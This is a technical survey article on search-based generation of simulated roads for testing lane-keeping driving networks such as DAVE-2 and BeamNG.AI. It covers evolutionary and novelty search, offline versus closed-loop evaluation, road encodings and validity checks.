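# Search-based road generation for testing lane-keeping systems in driving simulators

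## Lane-keeping systems, driving simulators and evolutionary search

A lane-keeping system is software that steers a car so that it stays in its lane. Search-based road generation tests this software in a simulator. A search algorithm generates a road, the software drives it, and the algorithm uses the result to generate a harder one. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles*, give the usual reasons for working in simulation: driving a real car for the millions of kilometres that a robust check would take is too expensive, while simulated drives are cheap and easy to reproduce. Lane keeping became a common subject for these tests because it matters for safety and suits controlled testing.

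### The two usual drivers

The software under test is called the driving agent. Two agents often used in this field, DAVE-2 and BeamNG.AI, work in very different ways.

DAVE-2 is a steering network that NVIDIA published in 2016. It takes the image from a front-facing camera and returns a steering command, with no separate stage that finds lane markings or plans a path. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, trained it by imitation. People drove cars with three cameras behind the windscreen while a computer recorded the video and the steering together. Each training example pairs one image with the steering command at that moment, written as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02 and a straight road gives 0, whereas r itself would be infinite on a straight. Training then adjusts the network's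 weights to make the mean squared error as small as possible:

error = (1/N) · Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ the recorded command, f(xᵢ) the network's command and N the number of examples. The team had collected about 72 hours of driving data by March 2016. They kept only the stretches in which the driver stayed in a lane, sampled ten images a second, and included extra images of curves so that the network would not simply learn to go straight.

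A network trained only to imitate recordings of good driving slowly drifts off the road, because good drivers stay near the middle of the lane and the recordings rarely show the view from anywhere else. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added images that show the car shifted sideways or turned away from the road's direction. Some came from the left and right cameras, and they made the rest by warping the nearest camera's image. They labelled each image with a command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

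*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) traces the idea of learning to steer from a human's example to ALVINN, a 1989 system with only 30 hidden units. The later DAVE-2 has about 250,000 parameters, in five convolutional layers that pick out visual patterns and three fully connected layers that turn these patterns into a steering command.

NVIDIA first tested the network on video recorded along about 100 miles of road, warping each frame to show the view from where the network's steering would have put the car. Whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator put it back and recorded an intervention, which counted as six seconds of human driving. Ten interventions in 600 seconds would therefore mean an "autonomy" of 90%. On a typical real drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time. That figure was measured on existing roads, so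 it does not show how the network would steer on a bend shaped differently from any on those roads.

Most road-generation studies retrain the DAVE-2 design inside a simulator, using a program instead of a human driver. That program is often BeamNG.AI, the rule-based driver that ships with the BeamNG simulator. It needs no camera because it is given the geometry of the whole road in advance. It plans a trajectory that keeps the car as close as possible to the speed limit while holding it in the lane as far as it can. Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues (2022), in *SBST Tool Competition 2022*, recorded camera images and steering angles while BeamNG.AI drove along the lane centre, discarded the data in which the car left the lane, and trained DAVE-2 on the rest. Unless shifted images are added, as NVIDIA did, a network trained this way gets few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

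"DAVE-2" refers to a network design, so two studies that test DAVE-2 may be testing models that drive quite differently. Descriptions of the design also vary. Gambi and colleagues describe three convolutional layers followed by five fully connected ones, while NVIDIA's original has five convolutional and three fully connected layers, so either their description or their network differs from the original.

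The two agents can also fail for different reasons. BeamNG.AI uses no camera images, so when it leaves the lane, the likely cause is a poor plan or too much speed for the bend. DAVE-2 may fail for the same physical reasons or because it misinterprets the camera image. Raw failure counts for the two are also seldom comparable. For example, Gambi and colleagues let BeamNG.AI drive at up to 70 km/h and DAVE-2 at up to 35 km/h, and compensated for DAVE-2's lower speed with a stricter OOB tolerance, the share of the car that may lie outside the lane before the test counts as failed.

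### One simulated test

BeamNG started as a driving game and has a research version, BeamNG.tech. Its developer, also called BeamNG, says the simulator models a vehicle as nodes joined by deformable beams, so the car's handling results from how its parts behave. A Python interface lets other programs build roads, start drives and read the results.

A test begins as a list of (x, y) points on a flat map. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, started from roads of ten points spaced 25 metres apart. Their tool fits a smooth curve through the points and checks that the road is valid, for instance that it does not cross itself. It then writes the points to a file, from which BeamNG renders a two-lane asphalt road with a yellow centre line and white edge lines, surrounded by grass on a clear day. The car has to drive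 in the right-hand lane from the first point to the last, with no other traffic.

In each simulation step, the camera delivers an image, the network returns a steering angle, the physics engine moves the car, and the next image shows the road from the new position. The test is closed-loop because the network's steering affects the images it receives next, so a small error can grow or be corrected over time.

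The simulator logs the car's position throughout the drive. Riccio and Tonella use this log to compute the lane margin at each moment, w/2 − d, where w is the width of the lane and d is the distance between the car's centre of mass and the lane centre. They score the drive by its smallest margin. In a lane four metres wide, a car that strays at most 0.5 metres from the centre scores 1.5, and a car that strays 2.3 metres scores −0.3. The log also shows whether the car passed or failed. In *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025), each test starts a new simulation, which stops as soon as the car breaks the out-of-bounds limit (a fail) or reaches the finish line (a pass).

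All this takes time. Ten points 25 metres apart make a road of at least 225 metres, and the car in Riccio and Tonella's experiment drove at 15 miles per hour, so one drive lasts about 34 seconds of simulated time, before counting the work of building the road and loading the scene. The same paper also tests a network that reads handwritten digits, where one test is a single pass through the network. The difference shows in the size of the two searches:

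| | Digit images | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates kept at a time | 100 | 12 |
| Rounds of search | 4,000 | 100 |
| New candidates in all (product) | 400,000 | 1,200 |

At 34 seconds each, 1,200 drives take more than 11 hours. A search on the scale of the digit experiment would take about 157 days. Because these algorithms are partly random, researchers also have to repeat every run several times.

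There are too many possible roads to test them all. If each of the nine segments in a ten-point road could point in any of 360 directions, there would be about 10²³ roads. Most would be invalid, but the rest would still be far too many to drive. Nearly every method in the field is designed to work within a limited number of drives. Some methods test roads where failure looks likely, while others try to predict the outcome without driving. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues, who study such predictions, used data from SensoDat, an existing collection of more than 32,000 BeamNG.tech tests with known outcomes.

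### Evolutionary search on seven small roads

Evolutionary search, of which genetic algorithms are the best-known form, improves a population of candidate solutions over many rounds, called generations. A fitness function scores each candidate, and the better candidates produce the next generation. New candidates come from crossover, which combines parts of two parents, and mutation, which makes a small random change to one parent. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) illustrates both on roads made of straight segments. In its example, crossover swaps everything after the third segment between two roads, and mutation turns the last segment of a road by 10 degrees.

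The worked example below uses only the same two operations, with invented numbers. Each road has five segments of equal length and is written as a list of the segments' compass directions in degrees. The search minimises the fitness, which is the smallest lane margin during the drive, in metres.

| Road | Segment directions | Smallest lane margin | Total turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 10, 20, 60, 70 | 0.9 | 70° |
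| B | 0, 30, 60, 60, 20 | 0.7 | 100° |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 0° |
| D | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | 1.5 | 40° |
| E | 0, 10, 20, 60, 20 | 0.3 | 100° |
| F | 0, 30, 60, 60, 70 | 1.1 | 70° |
| G | 0, 10, 20, 60, 10 | −0.2 | 110° |

Roads A to D are the starting population. The driver has the most difficulty on A and B, so they become the parents. Crossover joins the first three segments of A to the last two of B, which gives E, and the first three of B to the last two of A, which gives F. E has a sharp right turn immediately followed by a sharp left, and the margin drops to 0.3. F is easier than either parent, which happens often. Mutation then rotates the last segment of E by 10 degrees and produces G, on which the car's centre leaves the lane. The search finds this failure in seven drives by selecting and varying the hardest roads, without a model of which bends are difficult.

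This search would keep making sharper kinks because the fitness function doesn't penalise them. A tester may prefer to find a failure on a gentle road, where it is harder to excuse. That adds a second objective, to keep the total turning low (the last column). Adding the two numbers together would require someone to decide how many degrees of turning count as much as a metre of margin.

Pareto dominance avoids that decision. One road dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. E dominates B because both turn 100 degrees in total and E leaves the smaller margin. A dominates F in the same way. No road dominates A, C, D, E or G, so these five form the Pareto front. If one of them is better than another on one objective, it is worse on the other objective.

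NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that Deb and colleagues published in 2002, bases its selection on this idea, and many road generators use it. It pools parents and offspring, sorts them into successive fronts, and fills the next population from the first front downwards. If there is room for four roads and the first front has five, NSGA-II drops the most crowded one. For each objective, it measures the gap between a road's two neighbours along the front as a share of the whole range, then adds the gaps for both objectives. The two ends of the front, C and G, always stay. Of the others, E has the smallest sum, about 0.91, compared with 1.09 for D and 1.15 for A, so NSGA-II drops E, although it is the second most dangerous road of the seven. The straight road C is useless as a test but stays because no other road turns less. NSGA-II keeps a spread of compromises between the objectives, so the tester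 has to pick roads from the useful end of the front.

Roads with a wide range of scores can still be very similar. Once G has failed, the easiest way to find another failure is to alter G slightly, and a search can use its whole budget on near-copies of one bend. Novelty search avoids this by rewarding candidates that differ from earlier ones. The algorithm keeps an archive and measures each new candidate's distance from its nearest neighbour in it. Suppose two more roads fail, H (0, 10, 20, 60, 0) and J (0, −40, −40, 10, 10), and distance is the sum of the differences in direction. H is 10 degrees from G and J is 160 degrees away, so J gets the higher reward even if the car strayed further on H. The archive also stops the population from returning to areas it has already explored.

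Riccio and Tonella added such a reward after preliminary runs without it got stuck and covered only a tiny part of the target boundary. The reward weakens the push towards the best fitness. The result also depends on how distance is measured, since two roads with different outlines may make the car fail at the same bend. None of these algorithms is guaranteed to find existing failures, so a search that ends without one may have looked in the wrong places.

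### Two questions and a safety standard

Researchers use generated roads to find where a driving agent fails, so that developers can repair it, and to judge the agent's quality. The number of failing roads is a poor measure of quality, because a persistent search will find some road on which almost any agent fails. Riccio and Tonella instead judge quality by the overlap between the inputs on which a system misbehaves and the inputs it is supposed to handle. An agent that fails only on hairpins no engineer would build is better than one that fails on ordinary bends, even if the search finds a hundred failing roads for each.

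Riccio and Tonella motivate their work with ISO 21448, an international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise when the hardware and software run as designed but the design handles some situation badly, as when a camera-based system misjudges an unusual scene. In their paraphrase, the standard requires developers to identify unsafe situations and show that these are "sufficiently implausible". A method that finds the roads where failure begins would let engineers inspect those roads and judge how plausible they are.

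The paraphrase is a little loose. The document they cite, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), was a preliminary specification and refers to ensuring that the likelihood of a hazardous event is "sufficiently low". ISO (2022) replaced it with a full standard, which covers all levels of driving automation and adds a part on monitoring vehicles in use. The first edition, from June 2022, is still current in December 2026, though ISO has marked it for revision and opened a working-draft study for the second edition on 3 July 2026.

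The 2022 text sorts scenarios by whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, quote its aim as an argument that the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios is "sufficiently low". Such an argument has to consider how many hazardous scenarios there are, how often each occurs and how severe its consequences are. Road generation helps most by discovering previously unknown failures. It cannot supply the frequencies by itself, because the search deliberately looks for hard roads and the share of failures among its tests therefore does not measure how often a car would fail in ordinary traffic. Reichenbächer and colleagues want to estimate frequencies from data that production cars record.

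Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, point out that the SOTIF standard prescribes no technique for generating scenarios and no measure for the size of the hazardous set. They reviewed 159 articles on scenario generation and concluded that existing techniques do not yet meet the standard's requirements. They also divide a driving scenario into five levels: the course and surface of the road, its markings and signs, temporary changes such as construction sites, moving road users, and weather. Lane-keeping tests usually vary only the course of the road.

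## Steering error on recorded images and failure in driving

Checking a steering network on recorded images takes much less effort than letting it drive. A tester compares each steering angle the network predicts with the angle the recorded driver used, then averages the differences to get the offline error. This requires no simulator, and developers compute the error anyway because training minimises nearly the same number. If a low offline error meant that a network stays in its lane, much of the simulation in this field would be unnecessary.

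### Two networks with the same error

Offline error does not depend on the order or direction of the mistakes, but the path of a car does. For example, two hypothetical networks each steer a car at 10 m/s (36 km/h) along a straight road, where the correct steering angle is always zero, and receive ten images a second. Network A always steers 1 degree too far left. Network B alternates between 1 degree too far left and 1 degree too far right from one image to the next. Both have a mean absolute error of 1 degree and the same mean squared error.

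A simple car model, the kinematic bicycle model, gives the two paths. It treats the car as one front wheel and one rear wheel and ignores tyre slip. For small angles:

change in heading per second = v · δ / L

change in sideways position per second = v · θ

Here v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheel in radians, L the distance between the axles (2.7 metres in this example) and θ the angle between the car and the road. With a constant error, the heading grows in proportion to time and the sideways drift y with its square:

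y = v² · δ · t² / (2L)

One degree is 0.01745 radians, so A has drifted 0.32 · t² metres after t seconds. For B, each error to the right reverses the heading change caused by the previous error to the left. The car's heading therefore swings between 0 and 0.37 degrees, and the car drifts left at about 3 centimetres a second.

| Time | Drift of A (constant error) | Drift of B (alternating error) |
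|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.32 m | 0.03 m |
| 2 s | 1.29 m | 0.06 m |
| 3 s | 2.91 m | 0.10 m |

In a lane four metres wide, A's centre crosses the line after about 2.5 seconds, while B's would take about a minute. Both drifts also grow with the square of the speed, so the same offline error matters more in a faster car.

### Drift and recovery

The example leaves out how the camera's view changes. In a closed-loop test, the camera films the lane from further to one side as the car drifts, and the car's path from there depends on how the network responds to those images.

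Suppose A also steers 2 degrees to the right for every metre it is left of the centre, and straightens the car soon enough not to weave. It then settles half a metre left of the centre, where the correction cancels the bias, and can drive there indefinitely with a lane margin of 1.5 metres. Its offline error on images recorded from the lane centre is still 1 degree.

Without such a response, small errors accumulate until the car reaches states that never occurred in training, as *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes. The network may then correct too weakly or in the wrong direction, which takes the car to a still less familiar view. NVIDIA added its shifted images to prevent this.

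A network can sometimes recover without such images. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a network trained on about 3.3 hours of driving by a simulator's autopilot, with no examples of recovery. Alone on the road, it drove for hours and sometimes recovered from large deviations. Testing it on images recorded along the autopilot's path could not have shown in advance whether it would recover.

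### How well offline error predicts driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured how error on recorded images (offline error) relates to driving success. They tested 45 networks in CARLA, an open-source simulator of town driving. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data (0.2 to 80 hours). The team saved each network at several stages of training, computed the offline error of each saved version, and had it attempt 25 trips in a town and weather it had not seen. They correlated each offline measure with the share of trips completed. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one, ignoring the sign.

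| Offline measure | Recorded images | Correlation with completed trips |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Absolute error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Share of images with a large error relative to the correct angle | Front camera | 0.64 |
| Share of images with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |
| Squared error | Front camera, with disturbances added to the steering | 0.54 |
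| Squared error | Front camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |

Squared error on front-camera images, the usual choice, did worst. These figures may understate the relation, because the team discarded the worse half of the networks on each offline measure, and a narrower range tends to lower a correlation. The rows can still be compared, and changing the images helped more than changing the formula. The side cameras point 30 degrees left and right, so their images resemble the view from a car that has turned away from its path, and the error on them partly measures the ability to recover.

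Codevilla and colleagues also tried a measure that sums errors over successive images, so that a constant bias like A's counts for more than errors that cancel. It did no better than plain absolute error. A likely reason is that the images still come from the expert's path, so even a perfect measure of bias on them would not show how the network reacts after drifting.

An average error can hide a short mistake as well as a bias. The team examined two networks with similar offline error, one of which crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. The predictions of the network that crashed looked no worse overall, apart from a large error in a turn. A developer choosing among several networks would have identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons using the relative-error measure, but in only 6 using squared error.

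*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) studied lane keeping with three public steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, all trained on real video. Each network was tested on 90 scenarios in the commercial simulator PreScan, with varied roads, weather and surroundings. The simulator supplied images with correct steering angles for the offline test, and the network drove the simulated car in the closed-loop test.

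The two tests disagreed on 46% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda, almost always because a network passed offline and then failed on the road. Across the three networks, 224 of the 270 drives failed, and 150 of those had passed the offline test. Only two drives succeeded despite an offline failure, and both were close to the thresholds. The other 74 of the 76 offline failures came with a failed drive, but 83% of all drives failed, so even a random alarm would usually have been right. An offline pass was a poor predictor of a successful drive, since 77% of the drives that passed offline failed anyway.

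The thresholds contributed to this result. A drive failed if the car strayed about a metre from the lane centre, and an offline test failed if the mean error reached 2.5 degrees. Ul Haq and colleagues chose 2.5 degrees as the error that takes a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. That is correct if the car's heading stays 2.5 degrees away from the direction of the road. If the front wheels are off by 2.5 degrees, however, the car keeps turning, and the bicycle model above gives a drift of about four metres in that time. An error of 0.6 degrees would be enough for one metre, so the offline test was lenient and probably missed some failures. The threshold cannot explain the whole result, because the rank correlation between offline error and the car's greatest distance from the lane centre was below 0.5 for all three networks, and that correlation does not depend on a threshold.

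The team then looked for conditions in which the offline test would be enough, so that testers could skip some drives. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, the best rule for predicting agreement was right 71% of the time. For Autumn, the two tests disagreed on about 95% of curved roads, the kind that test generators mostly produce.

### The last three seconds

Ul Haq and colleagues attributed the missed failures to small errors that accumulate. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) challenged this explanation in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*. They replicated an earlier version of Ul Haq and colleagues' study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), in which offline and online tests disagreed on 44% of 50 scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. In every disagreement, the offline test had missed a failure.

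Stocco and colleagues objected to that comparison for two main reasons. Averaging the error over a whole drive can mask a few seconds of bad steering if the rest is good. The correct angles also came from an autopilot that followed its own path, so they did not correspond to the images the network received as it left the lane.

They trained Autumn and Chauffeur to drive a simulated track and caused failures by adding fog, blur, noise and similar disturbances to the camera images. For each failure, they took the 63 images from the last three seconds before the car left the road. They matched each image with the most similar one in the training data and used that one's steering angle as the correct answer. The resulting offline error flagged 16 of Autumn's 18 failures and all 18 of Chauffeur's. When they averaged the error over the whole drive, as the original study had, it flagged only 7 of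 Autumn's failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. Neither method raised a false alarm on the 18 drives without a failure. They also tried their method on a small physical car and found somewhat lower agreement.

The two studies address different questions. Stocco and colleagues show that a network usually steers badly just before it leaves the road. But a tester can only find those three seconds, and the images from them, after a closed-loop drive has failed, so the method can explain a failure but not predict it. The failures they studied also came from damaged images, which disturb the steering directly. A sharp bend on a clear day might instead cause a slow drift at first, with large errors only once the view has become unfamiliar. In that case both explanations would be partly right.

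### Newer driving models

Many newer models plan a path several seconds ahead instead of predicting a single steering angle. Their offline error is usually a displacement error, the distance between the planned path and the one the human driver took, and this measure has much the same weakness as steering error.

The clearest evidence on lane keeping comes from Goff and colleagues at comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance system openpilot. They trained one model on recorded human driving and two on simulated drives in which the model's own steering determined the next image it received. One simulation warped real images to the new viewpoint, and the other used a world model, a network that generates the next camera image. They then started each model slightly off its proper position in a different simulator, MetaDrive, and checked whether it moved back.

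| Training | Offline path error | Lane-centring tests passed | Lane changes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Own driving, warped images | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Own driving, world model | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The model with the lowest offline error drove by far the worst. These tests start the car away from the lane centre, so they measure recovery directly and favour models trained to recover. A lane-keeping system also needs to recover on real roads, and comma.ai has released both of the better models to users.

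*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted a later openpilot model and tested it in 433 scenes reconstructed from real drives. The car left the road or its route in 56 scenes when the model was trained on human recordings alone. That number fell to 16 when the training also included situations the model had driven itself into, with a path back to the lane as the target. Collisions with the vehicle in front stayed at 15, as expected, because the extra training corrects only the sideways path. In a separate trial, longer training on recordings gave the lowest displacement error of the variants compared, but also the largest increase in at-fault failures. The change in overall score was too small to distinguish from chance.

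Some offline scores predict closed-loop driving better than displacement error does. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results from several benchmarks. Across seven models, displacement error had little relation to closed-loop driving score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, while the values in their own table give about −0.14, and both are weak for so few models. The score from NAVSIM, a benchmark that checks a four-second plan for collisions, leaving the drivable area and lack of progress, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop score across eight models. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds artificial views from positions near the recorded path. Its score also followed closed-loop results closely, while displacement error showed almost no correlation. This fits what Codevilla and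 colleagues found with side cameras.

Eight models are still a small sample, and their ranking can change when training methods differ. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the model with the best original NAVSIM score ranked no higher than third on any closed-loop benchmark. The two models that led on two of the three closed-loop benchmarks had been trained in one of the simulators, so part of their advantage may come from that training.

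### Where offline tests remain useful

Offline error can still identify bad models. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares five models and finds that the one with the largest offline error also drove worst. Offline error ranked the better models less reliably. VAD had the lowest error, but UniAD drove best. Stocco and colleagues recommend offline tests for finding faults in training, such as a badly chosen learning rate or too few examples of some kind of road. These tests are fast enough to run after every change, whereas one simulation by Ul Haq and colleagues could take 20 to 30 minutes.

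Offline error may also predict closed-loop failures more reliably across versions of one model than across different designs. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which the two fell together as one family of models received more data and computing power, but this pattern did not hold across different designs. The comma.ai results suggest a further limit, because the relation did not hold there when only the training method changed.

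A large offline error can also be harmless. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that offline measures often penalise valid alternatives to what the recorded driver did, such as taking a bend on a slightly different line. Errors found by pixel-level fuzzing tools such as DLFuzz may be harmless too, because these tools alter individual images to change a network's output and cannot produce a lane departure. An engineer still has to let the network drive to find out whether such an error would take the car out of its lane.

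## How roads are encoded and checked for validity

A test generator's search algorithm must store each road as numbers, and the choice of those numbers is the road's encoding. In the yearly tool competitions that began in 2021, every generator submitted each road as a sequence of (x, y) points, and the organisers' software drew a smooth curve through them. The generators' search algorithms, however, changed different quantities, such as points, angles or curvatures. The encoding determines how much of the road moves when a mutation changes one of these numbers.

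### Control points

Riccio and Tonella's tool DeepJanus stores a road as control points and joins them with a Catmull-Rom spline. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study Using Simulation-Integrated Bio-Inspired Search-Based Testing* (2022) describes Deeper, which uses the same model. The spline passes through every control point, and its direction there is parallel to the line between the two neighbouring points. Each stretch of road therefore depends on only four points, the two at its ends and the next one on either side. Moving one point reshapes at most four stretches, or about 100 metres of road if the points are 25 metres apart, and leaves the rest of the road in place.

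GA-Bézier also stores control points but draws a Bézier curve, in which each position on the road is a weighted average of all the points. The curve starts at the first point and ends at the last, and usually passes near the others without touching them. Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa (2021) note in *GABezier at the SBST 2021 Tool Competition* that moving one control point changes the geometry of the whole road. On a curve with ten control points, though, moving the fifth by 10 metres shifts no part of the road by more than 2.6 metres.

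### Curvature along the road

Frenetic stores how the road turns instead of where it lies. Its encoding uses the Frenet frame, which describes a curve from the position of someone travelling along it. Each number is a curvature κ, the change of direction in radians per metre, which equals 1 divided by the bend's radius. To obtain points, the tool starts from a given position and heading and repeats two operations. It turns by the curvature times the step length s, then moves forward by s:

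θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ + κᵢ · s

xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + s · cos θᵢ

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + s · sin θᵢ

The example below has six steps of 10 metres, starting at (0, 0) and heading along the x-axis. Positive curvature turns left. The last two columns show the same road after a mutation that raises only the first curvature, from 0 to 0.03.

| Step | Curvature | Heading | Point (m) | Heading after mutation | Point after mutation (m) |
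|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (mutated: 0.03) | 0° | (10.0, 0.0) | 17.2° | (9.6, 3.0) |
| 2 | 0.02 | 11.5° | (19.8, 2.0) | 28.6° | (18.3, 7.7) |
| 3 | 0.02 | 22.9° | (29.0, 5.9) | 40.1° | (26.0, 14.2) |
| 4 | 0 | 22.9° | (38.2, 9.8) | 40.1° | (33.6, 20.6) |
| 5 | −0.02 | 11.5° | (48.0, 11.8) | 28.6° | (42.4, 25.4) |
| 6 | 0 | 11.5° | (57.8, 13.7) | 28.6° | (51.2, 30.2) |

The first point moves 3 metres and the last almost 18. The whole road has rotated around its starting point without changing shape. If its far end were 170 metres from the start, it would move about 51 metres. The same change to the last curvature would move only the last point, by 3 metres.

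In this encoding, mutating an early step leaves the shape of the later bends unchanged, so the driving agent faces almost the same test. But the road may now run off the edge of the map or cross itself, which makes it invalid without making it harder to drive.

Encoding a road as a list of curvatures makes some useful changes to the whole road simple. *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) uses four mutations from the Frenetic project. One sharpens every bend by raising all curvatures by 10 to 20%, and another reverses all the signs, which gives the road's mirror image. A third reverses the order of the values, and the fourth replaces up to five of them at random. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (Blattner, Birchler and colleagues,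 2024) describes Frenilla, a later tool than Frenetic, which stores 50 curvatures. A single mutation in Frenilla gives seven neighbouring curvatures the same new value, which inserts a complete bend.

### Angles and typed segments

Babikian and Varro (2024), in *OptAngle at the SBFT 2024 Tool Competition*, encode a road as the angles between consecutive fixed-length segments. This is similar to the curvature encoding, since the angle divided by the segment length is roughly the curvature. In both, changing an early value rotates the rest of the road.

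*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* stores each road segment as a length and an angle from the horizontal axis. Turning one 10-metre segment by 17.2 degrees therefore shifts the rest of the road by 3 metres without rotating it. But this changes the bends at both ends of the segment, whereas changing an angle measured from the previous segment changes only one bend.

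AsFault, Swat and AmbieGen build roads from typed segments, such as a straight or a left turn. In *AmbieGen tool at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition*, Humeniuk, Antoniol and Khomh (2022) give each segment a type, plus a length of 5 to 50 metres if it is straight or an angle of 5 to 85 degrees if it turns. Their example road has a 15-metre straight, right turns of 60, 60 and 75 degrees, and a 5-metre straight. To draw it, AmbieGen starts with a line at the centre of the map, equal in length to the road's width. It slides the line forward for a straight and rotates it for a turn, and the line's successive positions trace out the road. These slides and rotations are usually called affine transformations.

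One AmbieGen mutation swaps two segments, and the other redraws one of a segment's values. Widening the first 60-degree turn to 85 degrees rotates the rest of the road by 25 degrees, much as in the curvature encoding. But AmbieGen's segments are larger units than single curvature values, so it can exchange or pass on a complete bend that a search over curvatures would have to build from several values.

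### Encodings learned from other roads

Castellano and colleagues compared six road encodings in *Analysis of Road Representations in Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021). They searched for roads on which a lane-keeping system in BeamNG.tech leaves its lane, and assessed each encoding by the failures it produced and the diversity of the roads. Such a comparison is necessary because competing tools usually differ in both search method and encoding, so competition results can't isolate the encoding's effect.

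More recent tools learn an encoding from example roads with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a road into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and the decoder turns such a list back into a road. Training minimises two terms together:

loss = reconstruction error + divergence of the latent vectors from a standard normal distribution

The reconstruction term trains the decoder to reproduce the input road. The divergence term keeps the latent vectors close together around zero, so that neighbouring vectors decode to similar roads and a random vector decodes to a road resembling the training examples. After training, the search mutates latent vectors and uses only the decoder to turn them into roads. *AmbieGenVAE at the SBFT 2024 Tool Competition* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2024) describes a competition entry that works this way. Humeniuk and Khomh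 published the fuller method, RILaST, a year later.

RILaST maps 17 curvatures to 17 latent numbers. Changing one latent number can alter many curvatures together. In one example, changing a single latent number gradually turns a left bend into a right one. RILaST's training set held 10,000 roads from 50 runs of a genetic algorithm that searched for the highest curvature within the limit, without running any simulations. The decoder therefore tends to produce roads with sharp bends.

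Humeniuk and Khomh tested each method against BeamNG.AI in at least ten two-hour runs. RILaST found 3 to 4.7 times as many failures as the other methods, with no significant difference in how varied the failures were. A genetic algorithm using the plain curvature values did not find significantly more failures than random choice, so the encoding mattered more here than the search.

They also separated the effect of the latent space from that of its training roads. With a VAE trained on random roads, the best search found 71% more failures than the best search on plain curvatures. Training the VAE on the sharp-bend roads instead multiplied the number of failures by a further 2.4, so the training roads contributed more than the latent space. But a preference for sharp bends does not fully explain the results, because AmbieGen used the same curvature measure to choose which roads to simulate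 and found only a third as many failures as RILaST.

The two hours exclude RILaST's preparation, which took about 56 minutes to collect the roads and 9 minutes to train the VAE. Giving the other tools another hour would have increased their time by 50%, which is unlikely to close a threefold gap. A tester can also reuse the trained VAE.

A more serious doubt is whether the result holds for other driving agents, since the experiment used only BeamNG.AI. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) reports that AmbieGenVAE found an average of 48.8 failures of BeamNG.AI, while CRAG, a rival tool, found 41.2. Against DAVE-2, AmbieGenVAE found 2.3 and CRAG 16.8. AmbieGenVAE's lead over CRAG on BeamNG.AI was thus about 18%, whereas the RILaST paper reports 3.5 times as many failures as CRAG. The competition report describes AmbieGenVAE's training roads only as diverse and valid,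 which may explain part of the difference. The DAVE-2 result suggests that an encoding that works well against a planner may help much less against a network that steers from camera images.

### The three validity checks

The competition software checks every road before driving it. Panichella, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *SBST Tool Competition 2021*, list three conditions:

- The road must not cross or overlap itself.
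- It must not contain a turn so sharp that the car cannot take it without entering the opposite lane.
- It must lie entirely within the map, a square of 200 by 200 metres.

The software checks whether the smooth road stays within the map, because a curve can leave the map even when all its points lie inside. For example, the points (178, 60), (198, 75), (198, 100) and (178, 115) on a Catmull-Rom spline are spaced 25 metres apart, and their largest x-coordinate is 198. Halfway between the two middle points, each of those points has a weight of 9/16 and each outer point has a weight of −1/16, so the curve's x-coordinate is 200.5. This puts the centre line half a metre beyond the map's edge at x = 200, and the outer lane extends further still. This can't happen with a Bézier curve, which always stays within the convex hull of its control points.

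The sharpness condition is the least settled of the three. Blattner and colleagues know of no well-defined meaning of "overly sharp" in the literature. They allow curvatures up to 0.1, which corresponds to a minimum radius of 10 metres. In frenetic-lib, a code library based on Frenetic, the default limit in *freneticlib.representations.kappa_representation* is 0.0698, or 14.3 metres. A bend with a radius of 12 metres would pass only the first limit.

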